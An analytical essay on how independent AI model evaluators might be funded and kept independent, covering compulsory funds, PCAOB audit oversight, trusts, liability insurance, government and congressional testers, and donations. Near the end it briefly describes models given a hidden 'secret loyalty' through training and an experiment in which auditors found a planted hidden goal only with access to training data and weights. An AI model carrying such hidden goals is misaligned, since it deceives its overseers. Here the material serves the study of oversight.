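The shortage of qualified evaluators is a more serious difficulty. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the pool is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. Suppose only six IVOs can test a model's hacking skills. If two have ties to the developer and two are busy, the committee has two left, and it could hardly suspend one of them for sloppy work. The fund would pay for training and help new evaluators get started, but this would take time, and most of the institutions in the plan, including the administrator,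 don't exist yet.

The process may also be slow. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, and a round of bids, objections and arbitration could easily take that long. The administrator could assign an evaluator to a developer a year in advance, but the two would then have more time to become friendly, which could make the evaluator less independent.

Companies could start a voluntary fund much sooner. Under the plan in Tech Policy Press, each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million each at 2025 spending levels. The fund would choose the assessors and rotate them after a set period. The contribution is small for companies of this size, and far less than Anthropic expects to invest in its work with Accenture. But a developer could leave the fund if it disliked a report, and the fund could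 not force it to open its records.

### How similar arrangements have fared

American public companies and brokers pay a compulsory annual charge to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an audit overseer created after the Enron scandal. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) explains that the SEC must approve both the charge and the board's budget. The money pays for the overseer, while companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The PCAOB is therefore a precedent for collecting fees and re-checking work, but not for assigning evaluators.

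The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and other auditors of public companies at least every three years, and it publishes the results. Its inspectors look for audits in which the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion, even if the opinion was right. The PCAOB reported that the share of inspected audits with this problem fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024 across all the firms it inspected. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports that the share at the Big Four, the largest firms, fell from 26% in 2023 to 8% in 2025.

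Regular public inspections may well have pushed the firms to improve, but the latest figures look almost too good. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, questions them in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). The earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17% in 2025, but the reported rate was 8%. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year. By the time the PCAOB published these results, the SEC had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the board's budget.

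Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings after the firms complained. The board's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at Ernst & Young, and Kramer wants to know whether they recused themselves from decisions about the firm. Kramer admits this is speculation about a confidential process. The firms may have improved, but outsiders can't find out whether they did.

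The PCAOB's budget fell by 9.4% to $362.1 million in 2026 (PCAOB, *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*), and the board has approved a budget of $350 million for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The charge on companies and brokers fell by 18.4% in 2026 (Ho, 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*).

Some of these cuts may be sensible savings. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported in August that the board plans to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. That plan is harder to defend, because investors are the people who rely on audits. The board has also proposed dropping a rule that the largest auditors must hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

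A compulsory fee protects an overseer from the companies that pay the fee, but not from the politicians above it. A government that wanted to please AI developers could shrink a pooled fund or replace its administrator without changing any evaluator's report. Kalkar and colleagues think it may be wise to insulate the oversight body from political shifts, but they also want a publicly accountable body to approve the fund's budget, and it would be difficult to do both.

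Companies can also put money beyond their own reach by placing it in a trust. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears users' appeals against decisions about their posts, through a trust that Meta can't revoke. The trust initially received $130 million over six years. It also holds the board members' contracts, and its trustees must agree before anyone can end one early, so Meta can't easily dismiss a critic. But the board can't continue without further payments from Meta, so it probably has most reason to please the company when the money is running out.

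Anthropic could put several years of Accenture's fees into a similar trust without waiting for a new law. That would make it harder for Anthropic to punish an unflattering report by cutting off the money, although it could still end the evaluators' access.

The International Accord, an agreement to improve safety in textile and garment factories, is closer to the voluntary fund. Clothing brands choose whether to sign, and those that do pay on a sliding scale for a shared secretariat and for safety programmes in several countries. Kalkar and colleagues compare how the Accord and Meta's board are funded but not how well they work, so both examples are better evidence that companies will accept such arrangements than that the arrangements produce honest reports.

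### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed someone. More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association that inspected and insured boilers, according to Tech Policy Press. If its inspectors missed a crack, the association could have to pay for the damage.

In an essay for the online publication AI Frontiers, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes something similar for AI. Every frontier developer would have to buy a minimum amount of liability insurance. Before offering a price, an insurer would examine the developer's models and safeguards, using its own specialists or an outside evaluator. It could require the developer to fix certain problems, and it would reassess the risk after a major change, such as a new frontier training run. If a model harmed someone and the developer was liable, the insurer would pay up to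 the limit of the policy.

Suppose the law requires $500 million of cover, and an evaluator tells the insurer that the chance of a claim for the full amount is 1% a year. The insurer expects to pay out $5 million a year, so it charges $8 million. If the evaluator has missed a fault and the real chance is 4%, claims will average $20 million a year, $12 million more than the insurer charges. The insurer therefore has good reason to spend another $1 million on a more careful evaluation. It also has a reason to avoid false alarms, because they would raise the premium and the developer would move to a cheaper insurer.

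The developer would still choose its insurer and could look for a lenient one, but that insurer would have to pay for its own mistakes. The developer could also keep its records closed by accepting a higher premium, which Weil calls "a tax on opacity and misalignment", and a rich company might decide to pay it to protect its secrets. The insurer would have a reason to keep checking while the policy ran, but the public might never see what it found. Weil therefore wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and bear liability for false ones.

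Unlike the other proposals, insurance provides money for people harmed by a model. They would still have to show that the developer was liable, which they can't do without knowing which model was involved.

Insurers may not be ready for the job. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) explains that insurers have little data on how often AI causes losses or how large a typical loss is. Losses have varied widely, from 812 Canadian dollars for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot to the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. A fault in one widely used model could also lead to thousands of claims at once, but insurers usually rely on their customers' losses being mostly unrelated. OpenAI has reportedly been able to get only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks.

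Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had any record of losses, and that they can charge more when they are unsure. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey also think worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted.

Even a healthy insurance market might not produce careful inspections. CSIS describes a 2025 study of insurance against hacking by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. CSIS concludes that AI insurers will need licensed IVOs to tell them what their customers are doing. That recommendation suits Fathom, which promotes IVOs and sponsored CSIS's research. But the evidence on hacking gives good reason to doubt that insurers would do all the checking themselves. Compulsory insurance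 would more plausibly give evaluators a different client, the insurer, which loses money when they are wrong.

The incentive also stops at the limit of the policy. In the example above, a catastrophe that did $100 billion of damage would cost the insurer the same $500 million as a much smaller accident. Several writers have suggested ways to cover larger losses:

- Developers could share the bill for a catastrophe that any one of them caused. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that each would then have a direct stake in its rivals' safety, and so a reason to monitor them.
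- Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government scheme that charges developers a fee for each large training run, based on the estimated risk. Trout now works for a company that insures AI.
- AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but they can lose the money if a defined disaster happens.

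None of these could cover every disaster. Weil accepts that some losses are too large for anyone to insure and wants targeted public oversight of those risks.

### Government testers

Government institutes, which don't need developers' fees, could take on more of the testing. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues say they think government institutes are well suited to designing tests that require secret information and strong independence from AI companies. A test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, for example, might draw on classified research. But government testing is expensive and does little to help private evaluators develop. An institute can hire outside experts for part of the work, which brings in specialised skills but takes more coordination.

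Governments also have their own interests. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman worry about models with a "secret loyalty" to a particular person or group, instilled through hidden training. Commerce Department and military testers have good reason to look for loyalty to a foreign government or an AI company, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the president. American developers also depend on the executive branch for contracts and chip export licences, so they might try to please it without being asked.

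The three writers want Congress to set up its own technical team to test the models that officials use. This would help because opposition members usually have a strong motive to find favouritism towards a president. Testing would still be political, and Congress might cut the team's budget after an embarrassing report.

### Donations and mixed funding

There is a good economic case for funding some evaluation through taxes or donations. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) use a simple model to show why private companies spend too little on good tests. Society gains from improving a test as long as the extra value exceeds the extra cost. A company that makes tests receives only a fraction, α, of that value, so it stops investing when α times the extra value equals the extra cost.

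Suppose an improvement costs $1 million and is worth $2 million to society. If α is 0.3, the company receives only $600,000, so it won't make the improvement. The problem gets worse as models improve, because only a few experts can write questions hard enough to tell the best models apart, and those experts are expensive. Esposito and Zhang's evidence on pay comes from micro1, a platform for such experts, but the argument about α doesn't depend on it.

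Donors already cover some of this gap. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that AVERI, a non-profit, had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it needed for 14 staff and two years of work, or about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, a $50 million contribution to a voluntary fund would pay for a little over 100 people for a year, although testing a model may cost more than AVERI's work.

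AVERI's donors include some employees of frontier developers and a company that insures AI. The insurer would probably benefit if more developers had audits, while the employees may own shares that would lose value after an unfavourable audit. A mixture of donors makes an organisation less dependent on any one of them, but their interests may not cancel out.

America's Environmental Protection Agency and the worldwide motor vehicle industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies the effects of air pollution. One committee oversees its research and another reviews the results, and both work independently of the sponsors and of each other. An AI evaluator could similarly take half its money from a government and half from developers, so that neither could control it simply by threatening to withdraw. It would still depend on both, and either could force large cuts by withdrawing.

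### Who decides what evaluators see?

The table compares the proposals. Some of them would leave developers with as much control over access as they have now.

| Proposal | Who selects the evaluator? | Who pays? | Who controls access? | Who re-checks the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory fund | The fund's committee | Developers, through a fee | An arbitrator, if there is a dispute | The oversight body and other evaluators |
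| Voluntary fund | The fund | Developers, for as long as they stay | The developer | The fund, if it chooses to |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The developer, which may pay more for secrecy | The insurer |
| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | The developer, unless a law compels it | Another public body, if one exists |
| Donations or mixed grants | Donors or the evaluator | Donors, taxpayers or both | The developer | Anyone who can find the money |

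Dillingham and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how much access can matter. Researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. The auditors succeeded only when they had the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A team that could only question the model failed, and paying that team from a neutral fund would have made no difference.

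Only the compulsory fund includes a full procedure for settling disputes over access, and legislators could easily leave that procedure out. Developers would probably object less to a fee than to an arbitrator who can order them to hand over training records. A law with the fee but no arbitrator would make evaluators more independent, but they might know no more than they do today.

In Illinois, by contrast, auditors will be entitled from 2028 to see what they reasonably need, but the developer will choose them. The state could improve on this without creating a new fund. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an independent review of a financial firm and appoint the reviewer itself, at the firm's expense. If Illinois gave its attorney general a similar power, a developer that had hired a lenient auditor would at least risk a second audit by one it didn't choose.
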